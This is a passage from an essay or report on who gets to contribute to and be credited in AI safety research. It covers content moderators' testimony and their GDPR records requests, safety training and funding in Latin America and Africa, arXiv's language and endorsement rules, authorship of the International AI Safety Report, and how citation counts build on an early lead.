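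Zines can reach other moderators, but they are not the format academic conferences review. Miceli and colleagues found that their institutions often did not recognise the project's podcasts and zines as academic publications. People also asked the researchers, sometimes pointedly, what they had contributed if the workers were the authors.

University researchers have a milder version of this problem. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people, mostly academics in the Global North, who build AI tools with charities, hospitals and other partners. One said that a doctoral student could spend months getting a tool into use without a clear way to turn the work into a paper, while classmates published three papers a year. Another had fitted fieldwork into methods papers by presenting it as an "application"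 and adding technical improvements of little use. The researchers recruited people who had published in the field, so the interviews leave out anyone who gave up. A moderator without a university post has even less chance of getting fieldwork accepted at a conference.

Ranta's zine carries her name and a suggested citation, but some participants could not safely take credit. Three moderators of Meta content in Germany made a podcast under pseudonyms, with their voices distorted. They spoke German in case their accents in English identified them. Because they needed this protection, their podcast appears in reference lists under "Anonymous" and they are not recognized as its authors.

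Who gets credit also depends on which publication a reader finds. Miceli and six co-authors, one of them a data worker, thank the 25 participants in the acknowledgements of their conference paper. This division of credit is defensible, since the paper is about the organisers' method and cites participants' works under their own names. But a database of conference papers will contain the organisers' paper and probably not Ranta's zine.

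The last step is for someone outside the project to cite the research. Miceli and colleagues cite Ranta, but they ran the project. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, another former Sama moderator in Nairobi, lost her job unlawfully after trying to organise data workers, according to her biography on the Data Workers' Inquiry site. Her report for the project describes mental illness and drug dependency among African moderators, and Tighanimine and colleagues cite it alongside academic studies as evidence that moderation work damages mental health.

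So a moderator's knowledge can reach the reference list of a peer-reviewed paper, but this paper had close ties to the source it cited. Three of its co-authors, Okinyi, Kauna Malgwi and Richard Mathenge, had taken part in the Data Workers' Inquiry. The paper also appeared at FAccT, an AI ethics conference, so a bibliography built on the narrow definition of safety would probably leave it out.

### Degrees of participation

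People use "participation" for very different arrangements, and the differences affect whether anyone treats the participant as a source of knowledge.

| Role | What the person contributes | Who chooses the question | Usual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research subject | Experience, through an interview or survey | Researchers | An anonymous quotation |
| Paid annotator | Labels and other judgements | The client | Wages |
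| Consulted participant | Advice on someone else's plan | Researchers or the organisation that asked | Thanks |
| Co-author | Analysis as well as experience | The authors together, at least in principle | A name on the paper |
| Cited authority | A finding that other people rely on | The person, in their own work | A reference |

One person can have several of these roles. The five union members in the study by Tighanimine and colleagues supplied their own employment records, chose which documents to share, discussed the results and signed the paper. A sociologist extracted the important clauses and arranged them in tables. The paper lists its first two authors, both academics based in Switzerland, as equal contributors, and one of them as the corresponding author. The workers' involvement went far beyond consultation, but they did not have the same role in the paper as the academics.

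Co-authoring a paper doesn't guarantee that moderators will be treated as authorities on moderation. Readers may cite the paper for its legal method and ignore what the moderators know. Gebrekidan, by contrast, is the sole author of a report that other researchers cite for its findings.

### Inclusion that leaves power where it was

Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) warned in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* that companies could include many more people from the Global South without giving them any say. They considered two ways companies were doing so: data work and research laboratories abroad.

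They argued that data labelling pays little, teaches few technical skills and offers no promotion. Workers often don't know what their labels are for. Workers at Samasource (now Sama) earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. Those figures don't show how much more it could have paid, because they leave out its costs and number of workers. Their argument about control is stronger, because even a well-paid annotator may have no influence over what a model is for.

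A laboratory abroad offers better jobs, but the important decisions may still be made at headquarters. Chan and colleagues cited a 2020 study of 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Although 68% of the laboratories were outside the United States, 68% of the staff worked in the country. Four of the laboratories were in Africa and none were in South America. The head of Google's Accra laboratory was originally from Senegal but had been recruited from Facebook in California. Chan and colleagues wanted companies to promote local people into management and train labellers to build models. They also suggested that governments support domestic AI industries, much as South Korea had supported its electronics manufacturers.

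Members of Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, described themselves as "not just annotators or translators". The network was willing to help outsiders find annotators, but it would not support projects that treated Africans only as suppliers of data.

Later evidence on data work mostly supports Chan and colleagues. The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered let managers at Teleperformance, another outsourcing company, change workers' duties at will. Both companies could move workers to other sites, and Sama renewed one moderator's contract for a single week. Tighanimine and colleagues also report that Scale AI, a large American data company, stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. The evidence on laboratories is weaker, since staffing figures from 2020 can't show who makes decisions there now.

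### How often AI ethics looks at particular people

AI ethics research might include the knowledge that frontier safety leaves out. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) checked how much attention the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, gave to the people AI harms. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of all 535 papers from 2018 to 2021, and analysed 526. Two people independently coded 91% of the papers, and the kappas measuring their agreement were above 0.9.

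The coders called a paper concrete if it dealt with an existing use of technology, particular people or a specific social setting. They called it abstract if it treated fairness or harm mainly through mathematics, thought experiments or universal principles. Only 52% were concrete. They also recorded how far each paper dealt with AI's unequal effects on different groups. They found that 40% mentioned no effect on people or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing.

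The field was improving. The share of concrete papers rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021, and the share that didn't mention effects on people fell from 61% to 29%. The share that dealt substantially with unequal effects rose from 12% to 37%.

These figures probably overstate how much the field drew on affected communities. A paper could count as concrete even if its authors had not spoken to anyone affected, and Birhane and colleagues give an example. The news organisation ProPublica had investigated COMPAS, software that predicts whether people accused of crimes in the United States will offend again. Many later papers used ProPublica's data to test a fairness formula. Most of them did not ask why police arrest some groups more often, or whether a fairer prediction would help the people it concerned. An exception was a toolkit for auditing AI that Krafft and colleagues designed with the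 help of community organisers.

The high kappas show that the coders applied their scheme consistently, but another team might have defined the categories differently. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a paper on China's social credit system did not fit their categories, which they had built around the kind of fairness research these conferences usually publish. Silva and Oduro's count of papers with data from participants is a more direct measure, and it was much lower, even for ethics.

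### A model from road safety

Writers on AI safety often compare it with car safety, usually meaning seat belts, vehicle design and traffic law. *Rethinking AI Safety* (Becerra Sandoval and Jing, 2025) looks instead at how people on the road have protected themselves. It discusses the Pan-American Highway, the Green Book for Black motorists, and La Virgen del Carmen, the patron saint of transport workers.

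The Green Book is the easiest of these examples to apply to AI. It listed places where Black travellers in the segregated United States could safely stop. The danger came from the people a driver might meet, so no crash test could have revealed it, and the travellers knew most about it. Becerra Sandoval and Jing argue that people who live with an unsafe system have the knowledge to design protections when official measures fall short. The moderators who worked with Tighanimine and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they wrote tutorials to help other workers request their employment records.

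Becerra Sandoval and Jing also describe safety as something people feel and practise. These feelings and practices are harder to use as evidence, because people can feel safe when they are not. For example, drivers' devotion to a patron saint may be good evidence of how dangerous they think a road is, but it does not make a vehicle with worn brakes safer.

Community protection also leaves the work to the people in danger. A guidebook helped Black motorists avoid hostile towns but did not make those towns less hostile. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Ralph Nader, who campaigned for stronger government regulation of cars, and calls for rules that make AI companies better at noticing and acting on harm. The two approaches work well together because regulators need people to report dangers to them.

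### Whether testimony generalises

A sceptical safety researcher could believe everything in Ranta's zine and still doubt that it reveals much about data work in general. The Data Workers' Inquiry recruited people who were already organising their colleagues, partly because they would be better able to handle the risks. These recruits may well have had more complaints than the average worker. The project's method comes from a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, and its organisers are open about their politics. When one participant supported free-market policies, the organisers were unsure how far the method should accommodate such views.

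Tighanimine and colleagues do not claim that their five moderators are representative. The same five moderators also co-authored *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025), so the two papers are not independent sources of testimony.

How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. Estimating what share of moderators develop trauma requires a representative sample, but one signed agreement is enough to prove that a company has used a particular secrecy clause. Safety researchers already accept a single successful attack as proof that a model's safeguards can fail. Other researchers can repeat an attack, though, while readers of testimony have to trust the witness or look for other evidence.

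Tighanimine and colleagues looked for other evidence using the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to copies of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. The researchers argued that the law also covered Sama's and Teleperformance's African workers because both companies have operations in Europe. Two moderators requested their data from Sama and three from Teleperformance. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied. The requests took from November 2024 to March 2025, and at one point Teleperformance sent a link that did not work. Four of the five moderators eventually received a contract or appointment letter, and the two from Sama also received their secrecy agreements.

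The documents support an important part of the moderators' account. One Teleperformance worker recalled being told when hired that the job would involve only translation. The worker's papers gave the title "Swahili customer representative grade A", although the work included moderation. A Sama document describing another moderator's duties didn't include the words "content moderation" or mention disturbing material. These papers can't prove what a recruiter said, but they show that the companies left the nature of the work out of the written terms.

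Comparing workplaces can help separate local problems from general ones. Krystal Kauffman, an experienced data worker who helped run the Data Workers' Inquiry, writes in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Dual roles in the Data Workers' Inquiry project* that she had not realised most moderators have to fight for even a few minutes' break. So one data worker can't speak for all of them. German and Kenyan moderators held a workshop in Nairobi in August 2024. According to the Data Workers' Inquiry, Kenyan data workers heard there how moderators in Essen had won better conditions. If moderators in both countries report the same injury, the job itself is a more likely cause than Kenyan labour law. A survey could then measure how common the injury is.

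### Who benefits from taking part

Some people who want researchers to listen to affected communities worry that taking part in research exploits those communities. Researchers can gain publications and a reputation for caring, while workers risk their jobs and relive painful experiences. Chan and colleagues cite a warning by Sloane and others about "participation-washing", in which a project seems legitimate merely because somebody took part.

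The Data Workers' Inquiry tried to prevent this by paying participants and giving them ownership of their work. It paid €35 an hour, the rate for an entry-level researcher in Germany, for 50 to 70 hours of work. The total of €1,750 to €2,450 was roughly four to six months' pay at the rate in one of the recovered Sama offer letters. Participants also decided whether to use their names. Such pay answers the complaint about free labour, but it could also make a risky project hard for a poor person to refuse.

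Going back over stories of sexual violence retraumatised Ranta, and the organisers brought in a therapist for her and the other participants. Miceli and colleagues admit that taking part was far harder on some workers than on others, and that editing a piece risked weakening its author's voice.

Workers gained more than their fees from the project. When Ranta learned that a group of migrant data workers were stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs, she and the organisers set up a fund that paid for 11 women to get passports and travel home. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker living in Colombia, made an animated film in consultation with other workers and later testified at the European Parliament. The moderators who requested their records got documents they could use in a labour dispute, though they would need legal help because of the secrecy agreements. These benefits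 are real, though the evidence for them comes from the people who ran the projects. Neither team reports that an AI developer changed how it trains or tests a model.

Review by communities has the same weakness, since the organisation under review can ignore the results. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, and ask who pays for such assessments and how organisations respond to them. Sama's response to an outside review was mixed. Sama met none of the required standards when Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions, first assessed it. The company then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023, but its score had fallen to three by the 2024/25 assessment.

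## Who is able to do safety research and publish it

The content moderators who published what they knew had salaried academics to help them, legal advice and a conference to submit to. Someone who wants to do safety research in Bogotá or Harare needs similar help. They have to learn the subject, find a mentor, earn a living, pay for computing time, sometimes get a visa, write in English and find somewhere to publish. Any of these steps can stop people, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

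A Brazilian researcher mapped AI safety work in Latin America in June 2026. The map concentrates on catastrophic risk and mostly leaves out AI ethics. Its author says it covers Brazil better than Mexico, Central America or the Caribbean.

### Training and mentors

Two of the region's best-known training programmes have closed: Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The largest group still running is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members. It teaches courses with the training organisation BlueDot Impact, holds weekly workshops where members rebuild recent safety papers in code, and offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members have written about whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, and about having models debate each other so that a human can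 judge their answers. Most of this work has appeared as hackathon reports, workshop papers and preprints, some of it with established co-authors abroad.

A student in Buenos Aires can take a first course in AI safety and go on to write a first paper. Finding an experienced mentor nearby is harder, because the region's oldest safety group started only in 2022.

Hackathons are a cheaper way to start. In June 2026 Apart Research held a hackathon for the Global South, with 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a four- to eight-page report, and they submitted 216. The organiser in Bogotá published detailed results, as did AI Safety México in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*. The table compares their results with those of a longer fellowship in Cape Town.

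| Programme | Applied or registered | Took part | Cost per participant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá, one weekend | 179 | 33 | about $104 | 11 reports |
| Mérida and Guadalajara, one weekend | 106 | 65 | about $35 | 19 reports |
| Cape Town, three months | more than 1,000 | 10 | about $20,500 (budgeted) | research projects and posters |

The weekend costs are low partly because they leave out unpaid work. Apart Research also paid for judging and prizes centrally, and the Mexican organisers had free venues.

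Most participants were new to the field. None of those in Mexico had done or published AI safety research, and in Bogotá only two of the 13 people who answered a survey beforehand had published any. Many of the Mexican participants expected to build a product, and mentors had to explain that the aim was research.

Some of the newcomers did well. Six of Bogotá's 11 reports placed in the top fifth of all submissions, and one of its winning teams built a dataset of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones. Colombian teams won all three prizes reserved for Latin America, but Apart Research divided the prizes by region, so they can't be used to compare Colombia with Africa or Asia. Of the 19 Mexican reports, one placed in the top fifth and four in the top half. Part of the difference may be that Bogotá was more selective. It asked each applicant what problem they would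 work on and accepted about 60 of 179.

The Bogotá organiser's table, which relies on the locations teams gave, lists 14 projects for the two Mexican cities, while the other account lists 19. Teams working remotely may explain some of the difference.

Few weekend reports lead to published papers. Apart Research credits its 55 events, which had more than 6,000 participants, with 22 peer-reviewed papers at leading AI conferences, or one paper for about 270 participants. The ratio is rough, because some people may have attended more than once and several people usually share a paper. At that rate, the 98 participants in Colombia and Mexico would probably produce no conference paper. One Mexican team has gone on to Apart Research's fellowship, and nine of the 16 Bogotá participants who answered a later survey were continuing their projects or starting related ones.

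Mentors were scarce in Bogotá too. The event's best technical mentors could join only online, and teams asked for more in-person help. According to the organiser, most of Colombia's leading technical safety researchers live abroad. The organiser, who ran the event on nights and weekends around a full-time job, considers time an even tighter constraint than money or talent.

### Salaries and grants

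Anyone who wants to keep doing research after a hackathon needs an income. The map shows no university laboratory in Latin America that is dedicated to technical safety and has permanent posts and its own computers. The region's universities have strong groups in machine learning and language technology, so the shortage is specifically of jobs in technical safety. Without such a laboratory, a promising hackathon project may end when its authors find other work.

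The region's main funder of safety training and community-building has been Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The map's author believes it has given roughly $800,000 over a handful of grants. The Cape Town fellowship planned to spend about $20,500 on each three-month place. At that price, $800,000 would pay for 39 places, or about ten years of one researcher's time. Costs in Latin America may differ, and the grants paid for more than research, but this is very little money for a whole region.

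National research councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico also fund AI, but the author found no budget lines for safety. Reliance on foreign donors makes programmes fragile. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended effective altruism's outreach across the region. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and it funds much AI safety work. Local universities may also hesitate to join a field that looks like an American foundation's project.

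LANAIS, a network of Latin American safety researchers and organisers, describes efforts in the region as often isolated and underfunded, but gives no figures. The estimate of $800,000 supports the claim that they are underfunded, but does not show that funders treat Latin American applicants worse than others. Showing that would require data on how many people in each region applied, what they proposed and how many got grants. Few applications may have come from Latin America, perhaps because few mentors or institutions were available to help people write them.

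A fellowship in Cape Town had more money per person. AI Safety South Africa ran it from January to April 2026 with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems. Fellows received $3,000 a month and accommodation. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places. In an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the organisers said they had enough money for six fellows and room for up to nine more. Ten fellows took part.

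The fellowship accepted about 1% of applicants, which is at the low end of the 1% to 5% range for similar fellowships elsewhere. Limited funding was at least part of the reason, since the organisers wanted a larger group and had over 1,000 applications to choose from.

The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. One project tested whether AI agents could represent people's views faithfully in a group discussion. Another measured whether agents could judge when to share private information. The eight mentors named in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* worked at:

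- Google DeepMind
- the Cooperative AI Foundation
- MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington
- the University of Toronto
- the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen
- a university in Singapore

None of them listed an African institution. Research managers in Cape Town gave day-to-day guidance, but the foundation oversaw the research and set its general direction. The fellowship therefore did more to widen access to the existing research agenda than to change it. That may have been what the applicants wanted, since a well-known mentor can help a young researcher get a paper noticed.

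The University of Cape Town also has a more permanent project, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Its agenda is closer to the wider definitions of safety, with particular attention to harms such as synthetic images and disinformation aimed at women and girls. The UCT AI Initiative, which leads the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance, says the hub plans honours courses, quarterly hackathons and red-teaming workshops. It lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

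These are plans, so it's too early to know what the hub will produce. A university degree programme could still give people longer careers than a series of fellowships, and Latin America has nothing like it for technical safety. The hub also depends on foreign money, from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry.

### Fitting in, building in parallel and reshaping

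The map's author describes three ways in which Latin Americans have responded to all this. One is to fit in by joining laboratories, fellowships and think tanks in the North, as researchers from Brazil, Argentina and Peru named on the map have done. An author count based on affiliation would credit their papers to the countries where they work, so the region can remain absent from the count even when its researchers succeed.

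The Chilean centre CENIA coordinates LatamGPT, an open language model trained on Latin American text in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. The development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business have given it more support than any safety programme in the region has received. The author looked for systematic safety tests of the model and found none. Having its own model may give a region more control over its technology, but it doesn't automatically produce safety research.

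The author prefers a third approach, reshaping Northern methods for local problems. The map calls this *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, a term Brazilian modernists of the 1920s used for digesting foreign influences instead of copying or rejecting them. For example, researchers at the Federal University of Goiás developed MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese, and found that how often a model refused harmful requests could change sharply depending on which minority group the requests targeted. This is safety research even by a narrow definition, and people who know Brazilian Portuguese and Brazilian prejudices are well placed to do it.

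Some people in the region disagree that researchers should stay. One reader who had studied early careers in Chile replied that people strongly prefer local projects but rarely make a good case for their impact, and that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union. Leaving is probably a good choice for one person trying to reduce catastrophic risk, because the employers and the most advanced models are in those places. But if every promising researcher leaves, the next group of students in Bogotá will also have to find its mentors online.

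### Computing, access to models and travel

People often cite a lack of computing power as a barrier, but how much it matters depends on the research. *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Apart Research's invitation to the event's site in Da Nang, Vietnam, promised participants computing credits, but the organiser in Bogotá could not get any. Participants there paid for their own processors and used their own mobile data because the internet connection was unreliable.

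Stipends took 46% of the Cape Town budget, or roughly $9,400 per fellow, and computing took 2%, or roughly $400. The cloud company Lambda donated processor time, so the budget understates how much computing the fellows used. Still, the fellowship's main expense was giving people time to work. A researcher can test a chatbot's safeguards in Yucatán slang with very little computing. Studying how a frontier model's behaviour develops during training requires far more, as well as permission from the company that owns the model. A grant can pay for processors but not for that permission, which most academics in rich countries also lack.

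Visa rules can stop researchers from meeting mentors or attending conferences. The Cape Town organisers told donors that they wanted to give researchers facing restrictive visa rules an alternative. They chose a city outside the usual British and American centres and paid for flights, but fellows from abroad still needed South African visitor visas. According to the listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, fellows could get help with visa extensions but not sponsorship, and at least 30% of places were reserved for people from South Africa. PIBBSS has advertised another Cape Town fellowship, running from November 2026 to February 2027, that accepts applicants from every country.

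This evidence shows that organisers consider visas a problem worth planning around, but not how many safety researchers lose opportunities because of them. A useful measure would compare how often people of different nationalities are refused visas or miss trips after winning a place or having a paper accepted.

### English

Most of the field's events and publications are in English. The forum post *How Do Language Barriers in EA Conferences Hinder Global Collaboration* argues that the lack of interpreters at events limits participation from Latin America, but it offers no data and asks whether anyone has measured the effect. AI Safety México ran its hackathon mainly in Spanish, with support in English, and believes that this removed a barrier. That is plausible, especially for beginners, but there was no similar event in English to compare it with.

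Preprint servers have recently become stricter about language. Since 11 February 2026, arXiv, the main server for computer science, has required a full English version of every paper, not just an English abstract. Authors may use machine translation if it is faithful to the original. SSRN, a server used mainly in the social sciences, stopped accepting non-English papers on 1 December 2025, even those with an English abstract (according to its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*).

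Physics Today (2026) reports that about 1% of arXiv's submissions had been in languages other than English. Much of the online opposition to the rule came from French mathematicians, a group well established in their field. arXiv's officials said that moderators could not judge papers they could not read, and that English versions would reach more people. Its scientific director expects the rule to let arXiv accept more foreign-language papers, since moderators will be able to check them.

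The rule alone has probably changed little for AI safety because it affects so few papers. English is more likely to exclude people earlier, when they decide whether to take a course, contact a mentor or write a paper. Translation software makes writing a paper easier, but Gault (2026) reports that in May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit low-quality AI-generated papers. An honest author whose translated prose sounds like a chatbot might worry about being mistaken for one of them, although there is no evidence here that moderators have made that mistake.

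### arXiv's rules for newcomers

arXiv does not peer review papers, but moderators check that they are suitable, and new authors need an endorsement. Until this year, an email address from a recognised university or research institute was usually enough. Since 21 January 2026, as Library Learning Space (2026) explains, someone submitting for the first time has needed an established arXiv author in the same field to endorse them. For mathematics, *Math Endorsement* describes an automatic route for people who have both an institutional email address and a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted earlier. Either way, a newcomer needs a connection to someone who already publishes there.

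Getting an endorsement is a small formality for a doctoral student whose supervisor often posts on arXiv. Endorsers don't have to read the paper closely or check its results. A hackathon team without a professor in the field would have a harder time. arXiv suggests that such teams find people who wrote related papers and email one of them, but not many at once. A team in Harare with a mentor in Toronto might get an endorsement the same day, while an independent researcher in Ohio might wait weeks for a reply. The rule favours people with contacts, so how much it disadvantages the Global South depends on how contacts are distributed.

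*Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, accuses the endorsement system of disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages some groups more than others even if its rules are the same for everyone. The letter describes an unsuccessful request for an exception on grounds of disability. This is evidence that arXiv applies the rule strictly, but not evidence of a regional effect. Testing for a regional effect would require counts of endorsement requests and refusals by country from before and after January 2026.

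Since 1 October 2026, arXiv's newest restriction has limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. They reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

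Someone trying to publish a first paper is unlikely to reach this limit and might benefit from it. The chair of arXiv's editorial council told Gault that a small number of people were flooding the moderators and delaying other papers by days or weeks. The cap could inconvenience a supervisor or organiser who submits papers for many students. The size of both effects is unknown in every region.

An older arXiv rule may matter more to people with small budgets. Since late 2025, the site's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after peer review. These papers need little computing, and they are a natural way to argue that the field has overlooked a problem. People can still post them elsewhere, but fewer machine-learning researchers will come across them.

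The people who make these rules work mostly in North America and Europe. A French mathematician checked the 32 seats on arXiv's leadership and advisory councils and found nobody from Africa, South America or Oceania. Members from those regions would have been more likely to know how a first-time author in Lusaka can find an endorser, though they might have approved the same rules given the large number of submissions.

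### Who decides what goes into the International AI Safety Report

Some publications choose their authors by invitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had contributors from many countries, but they had very different powers.

| Group | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and writers | 34 people | Write the report, with full discretion over its content |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 named countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, among others | Give technical feedback on a draft |
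| Senior advisers | 24 researchers | Review the same draft |
| Outside reviewers | Companies, civil society groups and individuals | Comment on drafts |

The panel looks fairly balanced by the traditional list of Global South countries, which includes China and Singapore. At least 13 of the 29 named countries are on that list, or 14 with Türkiye. Only one member of the writing team is based in a listed country, in Beijing. The senior advisers fall in between, with one at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, one at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile and two at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Outside reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda.

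A panel member nominated by Kenya could tell the writers that they had misread a study or missed a danger. The writers would have to consider the comment but could decide not to act on it. Bengio and colleagues say that they incorporated feedback "where appropriate", and the chair had ultimate responsibility for the report. The panel could not insist on a new chapter, or restore bias and privacy after the scope had narrowed. Its comments may still have improved the text a great deal, but judging that would require the drafts and the comments, since a list of contributors shows only who had a chance to influence the text.

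The forewords suggest what different priorities might look like. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian government minister, wrote that AI safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for fair access to computing and data. Priorities stated in a foreword do not necessarily change what the chapters cover.

A good reason to limit the panel's power is that governments nominate its members, and a government that could veto findings might remove evidence that embarrassed it or its companies. Giving nominees a vote would also do little for independent researchers or affected communities, who may disagree with their own governments. Recruiting more writers from the Global South would avoid this problem, because they could be as independent as the current writers.

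The need for expertise in frontier AI is a reasonable explanation for who wrote the sections on loss of control and technical safeguards, since the Latin American map shows few senior safety researchers in that region. It is a weaker explanation for the sections on criminal activity, manipulation and labour markets, where an economist who studies call centres in Manila or a criminologist who studies fraud in Lagos could contribute without ever having trained a model.

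## How citations and co-authorship concentrate on a few institutions

A criminologist in Lagos who publishes a paper on AI-assisted fraud still needs other researchers to cite it, because citations lead newcomers to a paper and help its author get jobs, grants and invitations to write reports. The number of citations a paper receives depends partly on how good it is and partly on how other authors look for work to cite.

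### How authors find what they cite

Suppose a doctoral student in Berkeley is writing about how language models help fraudsters. The student will probably start with papers that colleagues have mentioned, then follow links on LessWrong, check the bibliographies of papers they already have, and search a database. They may also ask a language model. The paper from Lagos could turn up at any of these steps, but it is at a disadvantage at most of them.

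Colleagues tend to recommend the work of people they know. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* repeats AI researcher David Krueger's list of the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing at conferences. One reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Searching bibliographies finds only papers that somebody has already cited. This limited the part of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search that followed citations. Databases have a similar bias, because most search and recommender systems rank results partly by citation counts, according to *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023).

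Citation counts also affect how carefully people read papers. *Moving Citational Justice from the Print Age into the Artificial Intelligence Age* (Basaraba, 2026) summarises a study by Eamon Duede, which found that researchers tend to discover highly cited papers early in a project and give them more attention. They discover less-cited papers later, assume these are worse and read them superficially. The effect was weaker in science and engineering than in the arts and humanities, so it may be fairly mild in technical safety research.

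### Cumulative advantage

Cumulative advantage is the process by which work that is already cited attracts more citations because it is visible. The sociologist Robert Merton named it the Matthew effect in 1968.

Imagine two equally good papers on AI-assisted fraud, one from Berkeley and one from Lagos. Somebody posted the Berkeley paper on a popular forum, so it has three citations when the Lagos paper has one. Each new author then cites one of the two, and the chances depend on the citations so far:

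chance of citing the Berkeley paper = its citations / the two papers' citations added together

The first new author has a three in four chance of citing the Berkeley paper. If they do, the chance for the next author rises to four in five, and if they don't, it falls to three in five. Averaged over both outcomes, the next author's chance is still three in four, so the Berkeley paper would receive, on average, 75 of the next 100 citations.

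| New citations | Berkeley paper (average) | Lagos paper (average) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 100 | 78 | 26 | 52 |

The Berkeley paper's average share stays at 75%, so citing papers in proportion to their existing citations preserves an early lead without making it relatively larger. But the average gap grows from two citations, which looks like an accident, to 52, which looks like a difference in quality. The Lagos paper still has about a 12% chance of being ahead by luck after 100 new citations. If every author instead cited whichever paper a search engine ranked first, the Berkeley paper would get all 100.

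Nobody in this example is prejudiced against Nigerian researchers or needs to know where the authors work. A large gap in citations is therefore weak evidence of credibility injustice. The gap could still be unfair in the distributive sense, depending on why people saw the Berkeley paper first.

An early lead in citations can also have a good explanation. Perhaps the Berkeley team published first and deserves the credit, or had access to a model that nobody in Lagos could study. The final citation counts would look much the same whether the lead came from merit, access or a forum post that happened to be widely read.

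### How people gain standing in AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* helps explain which researchers get noticed first. It describes the people around AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues studied how forums, forecasting, prize competitions, careers advice and research papers hold this community together. Their example is an imaginary student at an American university who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's papers in the evenings. By the time someone like this writes a first paper, they already know whose work their readers will expect them to cite.

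Forums can confer standing quickly. Shazeda Ahmed, a critic who attributes much of the field's rise to hype and money, said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that people post research that hasn't been peer reviewed and others build on it very fast. People inside the field also describe its forums as fast, and many consider this an advantage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

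A researcher in Kampala can post on LessWrong without a visa or a conference fee. The Alignment Forum is harder to join. Applicants need "significant trust" from existing members, which they can earn by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. Favoring work over credentials could help someone from a little-known university, but they need the time to write many posts and the English to write them well.

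Prize competitions are open to people without contacts, although the judges still decide what a good answer looks like. A prize gave the Bogotá team with the drone dataset some recognition after a single weekend.

Funders give people time to work, and others also take a grant as a sign that the work is worth reading. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, its own main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. That is about 250 times Coefficient Giving's estimated funding for training and community-building in Latin America, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and kinds of work. Ahmed and colleagues describe how grants from the FTX Future Fund, before it collapsed, strengthened the AI safety community and its influence on outsiders.

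Friendships also matter. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Most people who hire would agree, and a small field under time pressure has even more reason to hire this way. But strangers then need more evidence of ability than friends do, which disadvantages people in cities like Kampala, who mostly don't know people in Berkeley.

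This community also overlooks researchers in rich countries. Some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability research don't engage with mainstream academic conferences and end up reinventing existing methods. So a safety paper that fails to cite relevant work from Dhaka may do so for the same reason that another fails to cite work from Boston, which is that the authors never looked outside their own circle. The researcher in Boston can more easily correct this, for example by giving a talk at the authors' office.

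### Safir and colleagues on AI ethics

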